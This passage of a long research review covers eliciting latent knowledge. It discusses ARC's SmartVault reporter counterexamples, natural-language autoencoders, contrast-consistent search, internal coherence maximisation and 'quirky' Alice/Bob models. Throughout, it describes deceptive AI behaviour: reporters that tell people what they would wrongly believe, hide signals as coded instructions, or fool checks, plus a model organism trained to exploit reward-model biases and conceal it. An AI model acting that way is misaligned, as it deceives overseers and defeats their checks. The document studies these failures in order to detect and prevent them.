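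A related plan was to compress the predictor's state before the reporter received it, keeping enough to answer the questions but too little for another model to reconstruct the video. A human simulator would then lose the evidence it needs. But the compressor receives the full state, so it can simulate a person itself and encode only what that person would conclude. This can take up less room than the truth, because the compressor can discard everything that people wouldn't understand. The most direct way to do this would require listing every possible world, so ARC had to assume that an approximation requiring little compute exists. ARC expected a real compressor to partly translate the predictor's state and partly simulate a person.

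Abram Demski's entry used the reporter to change the predictor's beliefs. Developers would alter the predictor's state as little as possible until the reporter changed one answer, for example from "the diamond is on the pedestal" to "the diamond is gone". They would then run the predictor from the altered state and check whether the reporter's other answers made sense. A direct translator should pass this test, because the alteration changes what the predictor itself represents about the diamond.

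A bad reporter could use one part of the predictor's state as a signal. While the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a person. If someone alters it, the reporter treats the alteration as a coded instruction and gives the answers a person would expect after the requested change. Altering the signal takes a smaller change than moving the diamond throughout the predictor's model, so a search for the smallest change would find that change first.

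Other entrants proposed training a sequence of reporters for gradually stronger predictors. The first predictor would be simple enough for translation to be the easiest way to answer, and each later reporter would need only a small update. Many machine-learning researchers similarly hope that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest because that takes less change than becoming dishonest.

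But a predictor may acquire a completely new way of representing the world. In the Game of Life, a predictor that reasons about moving objects might begin to simulate individual cells as well and average the two forecasts. Even if the cell-based forecasts have little weight at first, the direct translator has to add a full translation for cells all at once. Adding a human simulator for that part could be a smaller update. The reporter would then be honest about only some of the predictor's knowledge, depending on how the predictor represents it.

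ARC also described how four simpler suggestions could fail:

| Suggestion | How a bad reporter could survive |
|---|---|
| Train in simulations where developers know the truth | It translates in simulations but simulates people in the real world |
| Hide parts of the video during training | It makes the best human guess from the parts it can see |
| Reward answers that help people predict later footage | It already has the predictor's forecast and chooses the human explanation that fits it |
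| Train many reporters and keep those that agree | The human simulators agree with one another and may outnumber the translators |

Another suggestion was to train on a series of increasingly careful human judgements and extrapolate to the truth, much as *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* does with descriptions of its evaluators. ARC objected that the reporter might learn to imitate a judge who is better than any in training but can still be fooled. Telling the reporter how careful each judge was could prevent this, but the reporter might then behave unpredictably when asked to answer as a judge who could never have appeared in the training data.

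Like the case against the baseline, these counterexamples show only that success isn't guaranteed, and some of the bad reporters are elaborate. A reporter that detects altered signals and decodes them seems much less likely to arise by accident than one that predicts what a labeller will say.

### Attempts at an impossibility proof

*Implications of automated ontology identification* (2022) worked towards a proof that no method could do what ELK requires. Suppose a method always produces a conservative reporter, which says the diamond is safe only when it is. Suppose also that each new reporter can settle at least one case that people couldn't label before. Developers could add the reporter's answers to the training data and run the method again. Repeating this would produce better and better reporters, apparently without limit. It would be surprising if a few easy labels contained enough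 information for that.

A commenter asked why a reporter couldn't answer some hard questions without this leading to endless improvement. The argument doesn't rule out improvement stopping at a reporter that conveys only what the predictor knows, because it requires a method to work only when the predictor has computed something close enough to the answer.

Friedl and colleagues prove one theorem for perfect labels and another for labels with mistakes. The second shows that if an evaluator makes mistakes in training that a model can learn to predict, every agent that earns the highest possible reward in every situation imitates the evaluator. A penalty can avoid this result by making training trade some reward for a reporter with a better structure, and the theorem for perfect labels doesn't cover penalties either. Both theorems also set aside ontology mismatch, the source of ARC's counterexamples,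 so neither settles whether one of the penalties could work.

### Testing the idea of a second AI

In 2026, Anthropic researchers built a tool that closely resembles the proposal to make a reporter useful to a second AI. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models together. One receives an activation from the model under study and describes it in English. The other reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average of

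‖h − ĥ‖²,

the squared distance between the original activation h and the rebuilt one ĥ. Nobody has to label the descriptions as true or false, so the first model gains nothing by imitating a labeller. But the formula doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. To keep them readable, the researchers first trained both models on text summaries written by Claude and later penalised the first model for drifting too far from that style.

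The rebuilt activations accounted for 60–80% of the variation in the originals. The researchers also tested the tool on a model organism, which is a model deliberately trained to have a known fault. This one exploited supposed biases in reward models and concealed that it was doing so. With the descriptions, an AI auditor could find the cause of the fault without seeing the training data, which the researchers had not reliably achieved with earlier tools. However, the descriptions often contained false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned.

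*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) directly tests whether usefulness leads to truth. The experimenters trained the tool twice on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, starting once from ordinary summaries and once from summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with false statements. Claude then judged whether the claims in the finished descriptions were true of the text.

| Starting summaries | Variation explained after training | True claims before joint training | True claims after |
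|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70% | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 68% | 0.08% | 0.7% |

Descriptions that were almost entirely false were nearly as useful to the second model as the ordinary ones. One likely reason is that even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. When the experimenters trained the tool using only the final paragraph of each description, which concerns the end of the text, it still explained 67% of the variation. Anthropic's tool for its much larger Opus 4.6 model was accurate more often, with 64% of its claims about general themes and 24% of its claims about details being true.

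Quotation can therefore carry some of the information that ARC expected hidden codes to carry. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a version that receives activations from 12 consecutive positions in a text. Its descriptions copied 11.2 consecutive tokens on average, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A model that saw only the last 12 tokens, with no description, could explain 64% of the variation, compared with about 80% for the full tool. The researchers did not consider the copying a major problem because it did not lower the tool's scores on their other tests.

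Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for a private code in the descriptions and didn't find one. When an unrelated model reworded the descriptions without changing their meaning, the activations rebuilt from them hardly changed. However, the descriptions were weaker on a test of false claims. The second model, used as the judge, scored an activation's own description above descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative differed in one false claim, the activation's own description scored higher only 60.2% of the time in 35 cases, which is not clearly better than guessing. The training had never compared a description with a false alternative.

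Denamganaï suggests adding such comparisons to the training. They require someone to know which description is false. That was possible in this experiment because the false claims were about the text of a conversation, which anyone could read. If the claim were about what the model believed or intended, developers would have no transcript to check it against.

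## Can truth be found inside a model without any labels?

If nobody labels the data, there are no labelling mistakes for a reporter to copy. Some researchers have therefore tried to find out what a model knows from its activations or predictions alone. They rely on the fact that true statements must be consistent with each other. For example, the diamond is either on the pedestal or not, which we can know without looking into the vault.

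Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced an influential method of this kind, contrast-consistent search (CCS), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They expected few features of a language model other than truth to obey such rules, so a search for consistency might lead to the truth.

### How contrast-consistent search works

CCS starts with yes-or-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?" It turns each into a contrast pair, which is the question followed once by "Yes" and once by "No". One of the two texts is true and the other is false. The language model reads both, and the researchers record its activations at the end of each. They don't change the model or use the answers it would give.

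The most obvious difference between the two sets of activations is that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". A probe that detected only the last word would be perfectly consistent and completely useless. To prevent this, CCS normalises the activations. If φ(x⁺) stands for the activations of a "Yes" text and μ⁺ for their average over all "Yes" texts, and φ(x⁻) and μ⁻ for the same things with "No", the probe receives

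φ(x⁺) − μ⁺ and φ(x⁻) − μ⁻.

This removes what all the "Yes" texts have in common and leaves their differences, including whether "Yes" was the right answer.

A linear probe then turns each result into a number between 0 and 1, which is meant to be the probability that the text is true. With p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text, the loss for one pair is

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

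The first term penalizes inconsistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalizes low confidence and is zero when the probe gives one of the answers a probability of 0. Suppose the probe gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "No" a probability of 0.2. The consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, so the loss is 0.05. To get an answer, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. Here the average is 0.85, so the answer is "Yes".

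Neither term would work alone. A probe that always output 0.5 would be consistent but have a confidence term of 0.25. One that always output 0 would have a confidence term of 0 but a consistency term of 1. Training adjusts the probe's weights to minimize the average loss over all pairs.

Even for a perfect probe, the loss doesn't determine whether a high number means true or false. Burns and colleagues tried both readings on the test questions and reported the more accurate one, which requires knowing some of the correct answers. They also describe a way to choose between the readings without labels, at least in principle, using statements joined by "and".

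### The results in 2022

Burns and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and everyday reasoning. They left one model out of the averages because it had been trained on nine of the ten datasets. Across the other five, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly averaged 67.2%, after a correction for their tendency to favour one answer, and a probe trained on correct labels averaged 83.7%.

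They also tried to make the models answer falsely by starting each prompt with several questions paired with wrong answers. This had little effect on most of the models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. On the same model, CCS scored 82.1% with ordinary prompts and 83.8% with the misleading ones. This suggested that a probe could recover a right answer from a model that was giving a wrong one. The models were small and are now long out of date.

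Other researchers soon questioned whether consistency contributed much to these results. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which data vary most. It is about 97–98% as effective as CCS on the original experiments when applied to the differences between the two halves of each contrast pair, although it does not use consistency. Most of the success therefore seems to come from the contrast pairs. In those datasets, the truth of the answer happened to be the most prominent feature left after normalisation.

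### Why any feature will do

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss does not favour truth over anything else. Let h be any yes-or-no feature of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of letters, with h = 1 for yes and h = 0 for no. Now take a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Its loss is

consistency: [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

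confidence: min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, since either h or 1 − h is 0.

No loss can be lower than zero, so a probe that counts letters does as well as one that detects the truth.

A real probe's outputs only approach 0 and 1, so Farquhar and colleagues proved a second theorem for values in between. They start with any trained probe and any other way of answering the questions. Wherever the two disagree, they replace both of the probe's probabilities with 1 minus their value. In the earlier example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, which reverses the answer but leaves the consistency term at 0.01. The original confidence term falls from 0.04 to 0.01, but only because of a quirk in the formula that favours low numbers. Farquhar and colleagues correct this by also including 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ in the minimum, which makes the loss 0.02 both before and after the reversal.

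The theorems show that such probes exist in principle, but not that a linear probe can represent every feature or that training will find a useless probe. Probes that track different features can have the same loss, just as two reporters can match the same labels, so the learner's inductive bias decides which one training finds. Truth might well be the feature that training finds most easily, but the loss formula gives no reason to expect this.

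### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested what training finds in practice, using film reviews and Chinchilla, Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter language model. Each contrast pair contained the same review twice, followed once by the claim that it was positive and once by the claim that it was negative. With ordinary prompts, CCS and two other unsupervised methods usually identified the sentiment correctly.

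The researchers then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the other half. All the unsupervised methods dropped to 50% accuracy on sentiment, which is no better than guessing. PCA and a clustering method mostly detected which word had been added. CCS gave mixed results over 50 runs that differed only in the probe's starting values, and in many of them the probe identified the word with 100% accuracy.

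Real datasets are unlikely to contain such a strange feature, so the next experiment used an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copied. After each review, it gave Alice's opinion of whether the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. The unsupervised probes predicted Alice's opinion with high accuracy but failed to predict the review's sentiment. A probe trained on correct labels still predicted the sentiment well, so the activations still contained that information. A model trained to follow instructions was less affected, but it showed a similar effect when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times.

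Farquhar and colleagues mention a simpler explanation for this result. The prompt contained Alice's verdict and then the claim under test, so the probe could have been detecting whether the same word appeared twice. It would then match Alice's opinion without representing anything about Alice.

In a third experiment, the task was to choose the topic of a short text. Worked examples showed Alice answering correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. The prompt didn't give her opinion on the final question. On new texts about companies, almost half the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given, though they did well on other topics. PCA and clustering mostly gave the right answer.

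Word matching can't easily explain this, but the design has a different weakness. Each contrast pair ended with the statement that Alice chose option 1 or option 2, so a probe that predicted her wrong answer was, in a sense, right about that statement. The experiment still illustrates how a small choice of wording can determine whose view a probe picks up. In another test, on common misconceptions, telling Chinchilla to take questions literally made the unsupervised methods more accurate, but someone without labels would have no way to know which wording was best.

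### What a person believes is consistent too

A stray word in the prompt is easy to remove, but a labeller's beliefs are a more serious rival to the truth because they obey the same rules. Someone who thinks the diamond is safe also thinks it has not been stolen. Suppose that the predictor's state represents a theft hidden by a photograph, and consider the question "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" With invented numbers, three possible probes would score as follows:

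| What the probe detects | p⁺ | p⁻ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the predictor's state represents as true | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.0004 |
| What a labeller would believe | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Whether the video has an even number of frames | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The labeller's false belief has a lower loss than the truth, because a thoroughly fooled person may be more certain than a predictor that has to allow for several possibilities.

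Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have the same problem even if they test for more kinds of consistency. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) illustrates why. It measures the inconsistency in a model's probabilities by the amount someone could be certain to win by betting against the model. This amount equals the distance from the model's probabilities to the nearest set that nobody could exploit. The test is far stricter than comparing "Yes" with "No", but a person with false but perfectly consistent beliefs about the vault would also have a distance of zero.

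Burns suggested that there would be only a few such truth-like features, so people could list them all and work out which one was the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text, and large models can represent a great many features. ARC's proposed consistency penalty on reporters had a similar weakness, since a bad reporter could adjust its answers to make them consistent with each other.

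Real people contradict themselves, which might help a search for consistency distinguish the truth from what people believe. But the beliefs that matter here are simple ones that people form by looking at a clear picture, and these rarely contradict each other.

### How models represent other people's beliefs

The objection assumes that models represent what other people believe as well as what is true. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) tested this with short stories in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a jug with oat milk, and a colleague swaps the milk for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions. They added a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" and recorded the activations of Mistral-7B, a small open model.

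One set of probes was trained to detect whether the statement was true in the story, and another to detect whether Noor would believe it. Each set had a separate probe for each attention head, a part of the network that moves information between words. Probes on many heads could detect what was true. Probes on most heads could not detect Noor's belief, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers could, with more than 80% accuracy. Some of these heads encoded both, so a single probe could detect whether Noor's belief matched the facts.

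Zhu and colleagues then changed the activations to see whether the model used this information. Mistral had answered only 33% of questions about false beliefs correctly, because it tended to assume that characters knew what had happened. Pushing the activations in the direction that stood for "the character believes this, but it is false" raised accuracy on these questions to 66%, but lowered it from 95% to 85% on stories where the character knew the truth. A push in a random direction left accuracy on false beliefs at 33%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports evidence that representations of belief become more reliable in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions.

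Truth and belief may be less separate than they appear from two sets of probes. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave models with 7 and 14 billion parameters sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They copied small parts of the activations from one prompt into another and observed how the answer changed.

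One small set of directions held a colour, whether it was the colour Anna believed in or the real one. An intervention trained to change the model's answers about Anna's belief changed its answers about reality almost as strongly. A different set of directions, active at the end of the question, determined which of the two colours the model gave. In every case, copying these from a prompt about belief made the model give Anna's colour, and copying them from a prompt about reality made it give the true colour. Removing the directions for reality from one model reduced its accuracy on questions about the real colour from 100% to 2%.

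If larger models work the same way, the wording of a question may largely determine whether a probe picks up the facts or someone's belief about them. It is somewhat reassuring that the models usually gave the real colour when the question mentioned neither belief nor reality. But the texts were very short and stated both colours outright, whereas the SmartVault predictor would have to infer both the theft and what the labeller would believe after watching the video.

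A model can also play a character without much change in how it represents the truth. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures such as Darwin. They used a probe trained on labelled statements, scaled so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. After training, the model almost always answered in character, but the scores of false statements that the figure would have believed rose by only 0.05.

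Those statements ended up at 0.43, which implies they scored about 0.38 before the role-play. The probe therefore scored once-believed falsehoods well above ordinary ones. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that such probes may partly detect something related to truth, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. A probe like that would be risky in the SmartVault, where the most likely statement after a normal-looking video is that nothing has happened.

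### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues, including Burns, described a different approach, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025). ICM labels a dataset using the model's own predictions rather than its activations. It looks for a set of labels that are mutually predictable, meaning that any one label could be guessed from all the others.

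The model first reads a list of claims with their labels, then one more claim, and predicts whether its label is "True" or "False". If D is the full set of labelled claims, the score for predictability is

P(D) = Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims),

where xᵢ is a claim and yᵢ its label. This score alone would often favour giving every claim the same label, which is very easy to predict. ICM therefore subtracts the number of contradictions I(D), such as two different answers to one sum that are both labelled "True". The full score is

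U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D),

where α sets the balance between the two parts and usually starts at 50.

There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so ICM starts by giving random labels to about eight claims. It then picks another claim, gives it the label that the model finds most likely in view of the others, and repairs any contradictions. If the score rises, ICM keeps the change. If the score falls, ICM still keeps the change with probability exp(Δ/T), where Δ is the (negative) change in score and T is a "temperature" that falls from 10 towards 0.01. A change that lowers the score by 5 points has a 61% chance of being kept at the start and practically none at the end. Accepting some losses early helps the search escape from poor first guesses. Finally, the researchers train the model on the finished labels or give it the labels as examples.

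Unlike CCS, this procedure can determine which answers are true and which are false. A claim such as "honesty is more harmless than lying" and its reverse need opposite labels, and a model trained on human text is more likely to label the first "True".

Wen and colleagues compared ICM with training on existing labels. These labels were the correct answers for three of the tasks, but came from individual crowdworkers for the task of comparing chatbot replies.

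| Task | Existing labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% | 79.7% | not tested |

The last task is the most relevant to ELK because the model does it much better than people do. Five human labellers were right only about 60% of the time, so training on their labels would have wasted much of the model's ability.

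The researchers also used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of chatbot replies, trained a reward model on them, and used that model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Another reward model graded this assistant against one trained with Anthropic's high-quality human labels. The ICM assistant scored as well on average, doing better at chat and safety and worse at maths and code. An earlier announcement, *Unsupervised Elicitation* by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, claimed that an assistant based on a smaller model, Haiku 3.5, did better than the human-supervised version.

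To find a task that ICM couldn't do, the researchers made up a preference for poems that mention the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, since nothing in the model's concept of a good poem favoured mentioning the sun. The method can only elicit concepts already prominent in the model.

### How much of the gain came from the search

These results are easier to match than they seem. In a January 2026 post, *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tried much simpler methods on the same datasets. The models hadn't been trained as assistants, so they often did badly at first because they didn't understand the task. Showing them a few examples with random labels closed 53–93% of the gap between their performance with no examples and with many correctly labelled ones.

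The researchers then used bootstrapping, in which a model labels some claims and is shown those labels as examples when it labels more. Combined with a check for contradictions, this closed 83–100% of the gap. Most of what ICM achieved on these tasks therefore doesn't require a search for mutually predictable labels, although bootstrapping may favour such labels indirectly.

For the common misconceptions dataset, the contradiction check in the original experiment also used the correct labels. It required two answers to the same question to get the same label whenever both were true or both were false. If one answer was obviously false, the model could get the others right without knowing anything about them. This weakens the 90.9% result as evidence that the method prefers truth to popular belief, which this dataset should be a good way to test.

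Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM. With the official code and the original settings, the accuracy of the labels for chatbot replies rose to about 75% and then fell to 46% before the search had labelled 256 examples. Without correct labels, nobody can tell when to stop the search. Other researchers told the team of similar problems. On larger datasets of about 30,000 examples, training on correct labels improved accuracy by around ten points, while the simple unsupervised methods gained little or got worse. The team didn't test ICM at that size.

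### Does the theorem apply to mutual predictability?

Wen and colleagues accept that many prominent features can satisfy the CCS loss, and they present mutual predictability as the answer. Mutual predictability defeats the theorem in its literal form. Suppose someone labelled 1,000 claims by tossing a coin. CCS could give those labels a perfect score, but ICM couldn't, because the other 999 tosses don't help predict any given one. If the model gives each label a probability of 50%, P(D) is 1,000 × log 0.5 ≈ −693. For 1,000 labels that it can predict with 95% probability, P(D) is about −51.

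The objection about human beliefs is harder to answer, because beliefs also predict one another, and researchers can use ICM to find them deliberately. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, named a country or political group in the prompt and used ICM to label survey answers as that group would give them. When they showed these labels to Llama 3.1 70B as examples, it predicted the majority opinion in a country 71.7% of the time, compared with 71.2% with real survey answers. For American political groups, the figures were 81.9% and 81.0%. Other labels that were just as accurate but less predictable from one another gave results about eight points lower.

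The method helped more with some groups than others, and accuracy fell for Brazil. But the experiment shows that a set of labels can describe what people think and be highly predictable. If ICM had to choose between such a set and one that describes what is true, the two might differ very little in predictability. Suppose the model gives each label an average probability of 95% when the labels follow the truth and 96% when they follow what a labeller would believe. Over 1,000 claims, the second set's P(D) is about 10 points higher, which makes a difference of more than 500 in the final score when α is 50.

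The theory in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) fits this worry. The paper treats coherence as the likelihood the pretrained model assigns to a whole set of answers, and proves that optimising it works when the model's probabilities closely approximate the process that produces the data. For school maths, those probabilities probably favour true answers, because most written solutions are correct. For hidden thefts, they may be closer to what people would write after watching the video than to the truth.

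Nobody has yet run ICM in a situation where a model clearly knows better than people and people share one convincing false belief. The result on blog posts comes closest, but the human labellers there were mostly bad at the task and did not share a false belief that fitted all the evidence.

### When something is more prominent than truth

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built harder datasets to test what happens when a method could find some other feature instead of truth. They tested CCS, PCA and several other methods, and used bootstrapping in place of ICM, which took too much compute to run. All the models came from the Llama 3.1 family.

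Canavan and colleagues first gave the models two solutions to each maths problem, one right and one wrong, and added a statement that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. They suspect that the model represents the character's agreement more prominently than punctuation or tense, so unsupervised methods are more likely to find it instead of the truth.

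Another test used political statements that fact-checkers had rated, with nothing added to the text. A statement's accuracy was unrelated to which side it favoured. Although the prompt asked whether the statements were correct, nearly all the methods sorted them mainly by political leaning. Only ensembles of many PCA probes avoided this. So asking for the truth in plain words isn't enough if the model represents something else more prominently.

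In real use, almost all the examples may well be honest. The researchers trained methods to find malicious sequences of computer commands and measured their AUROC, which is the chance that a method scores a random safe sequence above a random malicious one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from them had an AUROC above 0.75. But CCS and PCA worked surprisingly well with a set of maths solutions that were all wrong, so an unbalanced set doesn't always make these methods fail.

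The other condition is that some questions may have no answer the model could know. In tests that mixed maths with statements of political values, every method's verdicts were nearly as strong on the values as on the maths. An owner who asked about the diamond could therefore get a confident answer even if the predictor had never computed its location.

These tests used fairly small models, and some of the datasets were artificial. Bootstrapping may also fail in cases where ICM would succeed. Canavan and colleagues warn that people most need these methods where they have no correct labels, and so can't check whether a method has found the truth or something else. A failure might go unnoticed until it caused serious harm, and better scores on ordinary benchmarks don't remove that danger.

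They therefore also tried adding a little supervision, training a probe simultaneously on the CCS loss for hard questions and on correct labels for very easy ones, such as which of two numbers is larger. The easy questions were supposed to direct the probe towards truth and away from opinions or political leaning. This helped in some tests but was not reliable in any of the three conditions.

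## Does a probe trained on questions people can check work on those they cannot?

Developers can also train a probe on correct labels, but they have such labels only for SmartVault plans that people can follow, and they need the probe for the plans that people cannot follow.

The probe then has to generalize both from easy questions to hard ones and from cases where the model's output is true to cases where it isn't. The second kind of generalization is needed because people who can check an answer can also train the model to give the right one. A set of checkable questions will therefore contain few cases where the model knows the right answer but gives a wrong one, and those are the cases ELK is about.

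### Models that are wrong only for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built a test that measures each jump separately and both together. They prepared 12 datasets of questions with two possible answers, and gave every question two labels. One label is correct. The other comes from a simple rule that makes systematic and fairly plausible mistakes. These are some of the rules:

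| Question | Faulty rule | What makes a question hard |
|---|---|---|
| Is this sum correct? | The first digit of the true sum should be one higher | Larger numbers |
| Is this city the capital of its region? | The capital is the region's most populous city | A smaller city |
| Is this city in the Northern Hemisphere? | It is if it lies east of Greenwich | A smaller city |
| Did this person write this book? | Yes, if the first name is right | Fewer reader ratings |
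| Is this review positive? | Yes, if it contains any of 2,000 positive words | Other language models do worse on it |

Each prompt also contains a name. The researchers trained a language model to give the correct answer when the name is Alice and the faulty one when it is Bob. For the claim "37 + 48 = 85", the model should answer "True" for Alice and "False" for Bob, who expects 95. They repeated this for every dataset with eight models (six sizes of Pythia from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B), producing 96 "quirky" models.

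The researchers called the easiest quarter of each dataset easy and the hardest quarter hard. In the main test, they trained probes on Alice's easy questions with correct labels, then applied them to Bob's hard questions. The model gives Bob's faulty answers to the hard questions, so a probe that follows the model's output will be wrong wherever Bob is wrong.

### How much of the truth the probes recovered

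Mallen and colleagues measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered (PGR), as in the experiments on weak teachers, but calculated it from AUROC:

PGR = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is the AUROC that a probe trained to predict Bob's answers gets on Bob's hard questions. The ceiling is the AUROC that a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts gets on Alice's hard questions. A probe that only repeated Bob's mistakes would have a PGR of about 0, and one that identified correct answers as well in Bob's prompts as in Alice's would have a PGR of about 1.

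The best method fits a linear probe to the activations from both halves of a contrast pair. It recovered 75% of the gap. The average floor was 0.53 and the average ceiling 0.87, so this corresponds to an AUROC of about

0.53 + 0.75 × (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 0.79.

The same method recovered 89% when the questions for Alice and Bob covered the same range of difficulty, so the step up in difficulty reduced how much it recovered.

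The 0.79 is an average of very different results. The next table shows how the best method did on seven of the datasets, and its last column converts each share back into an approximate AUROC.

| Dataset | Floor | Ceiling | Gap recovered | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.69 | 0.99 | 92% | 0.97 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.65 | 0.97 | 86% | 0.93 |
| Capitals | 0.89 | 0.93 | −103% | 0.85 |
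| Hemispheres | 0.53 | 0.87 | 92% | 0.84 |
| Squaring | 0.26 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.68 |
| Subtraction | 0.37 | 0.90 | 49% | 0.63 |
| Modular addition | 0.48 | 0.60 | 73% | 0.57 |

The share recovered can be misleading on its own. For modular addition, in which sums start again from zero at 113, the probes recovered 73% of the gap, but their AUROC of 0.57 is barely better than guessing. They had little to recover, because the ceiling was only 0.60. Capitals have the worst share in the table but one of the better AUROCs. The models had trouble learning Bob's mistakes about capitals, so the floor and ceiling were almost equal, and a small shortfall became a large negative percentage. For book authors, the floor and ceiling were the same to two decimal places, which makes the reported −276% meaningless. Subtraction is more worrying, because the models knew the answers well but the probes recovered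 only half the gap.

### Why the middle layers worked best

The choice of layer made a large difference. Early layers contained little information about the answer. Probes on middle layers usually continued to give the correct answer in Bob's prompts, while probes on later layers sometimes switched to Bob's answer. This may be because later layers are closer to the output, so a probe there more easily picks up the answer the model is about to output.

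Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe's margin over guessing was at least 95% of the margin on the best layer. A developer can apply this rule using only questions like those in the training set, without knowing where the model is untruthful.

The later layers still contained the truth, though. A probe trained on correct labels in Bob's own prompts reached an AUROC of 0.862 at the final layer, compared with 0.867 for Alice. That information was hard to find using only Alice's prompts. Bob's answers persisted too, since probes trained to predict them in Bob's prompts didn't simply switch to the model's output when Alice's name appeared. The models seem to have represented both answers, with the name determining which one they output.

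### Unsupervised probes on the same models

Mallen and colleagues fitted contrast-consistent search and a related method based on principal component analysis to Alice's easy questions, and each recovered 54% of the gap. The advantage of needing no labels is that a method can also learn from the hard questions. But when the researchers fitted both methods to all the data, including Bob's prompts, the shares fell to 15% and 36% respectively, or AUROCs of about 0.58 and 0.65 given the average floor and ceiling. The researchers had even used correct labels to decide which end of each probe meant "true".

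If these methods worked on Alice's easy questions, they usually worked on Bob's hard ones too, and they rarely switched to following the model's output. Ordinary supervised probes were more accurate but less predictable in this respect. Mallen and colleagues hoped that someone would find a supervised method that generalized as predictably.

On Mistral 7B, even this advantage disappeared when the questions were worded in ten or more styles. Contrast-consistent search, which is unsupervised, went from recovering 67% of the gap to none, while the best supervised method fell only from 87% to 83%. Ending every prompt with the same question about whether the statement was correct reversed much of the loss for contrast-consistent search, but lowered the supervised method to 65%.

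### How far the quirky models resemble the real problem

All these models are small and old, and the researchers deliberately trained them to give wrong answers, with a single name as the cue. The share recovered rose with the ability of the underlying model, which is encouraging, but the largest had only 12 billion parameters. Most of the experiments trained only a small set of added weights. When the researchers retrained whole models instead, the best method's share fell from 76% to 69%.

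Each model also had to track only two characters. Mallen and colleagues thought it implausible that an ordinary language model would represent Jennifer Aniston's knowledge in most contexts where she isn't mentioned. The truth may be more widely useful than her opinions, but the experiment doesn't establish how often a model represents the truth when the task doesn't require it.

The jump in difficulty was modest as well. A hard question in these datasets involves larger numbers or a more obscure town, and people can still look up the answer. Evidence about larger jumps comes from training whole models, and it is mixed. Earlier studies found that models trained on easy problems did almost as well on hard ones as models trained on hard problems. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found that training on only easy or only hard data fails to generalise across the full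 range of difficulty. These results are only indirect evidence about probes, because a model has to learn how to solve the hard problems, while a probe only has to find an answer the model has already worked out.

A more serious difference is in how the model produces its true answers. In Alice's prompts, a quirky model works out the truth and reports it. Mallen and colleagues point out that another model might never do this. It could always use a procedure, such as the human simulator, that doesn't track the truth but happens to agree with it on every question people can check. Developers who trained a probe on that model's answers would have no prompts like Alice's to learn from, and they couldn't discover this from the labels.

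### When two labels are the same label

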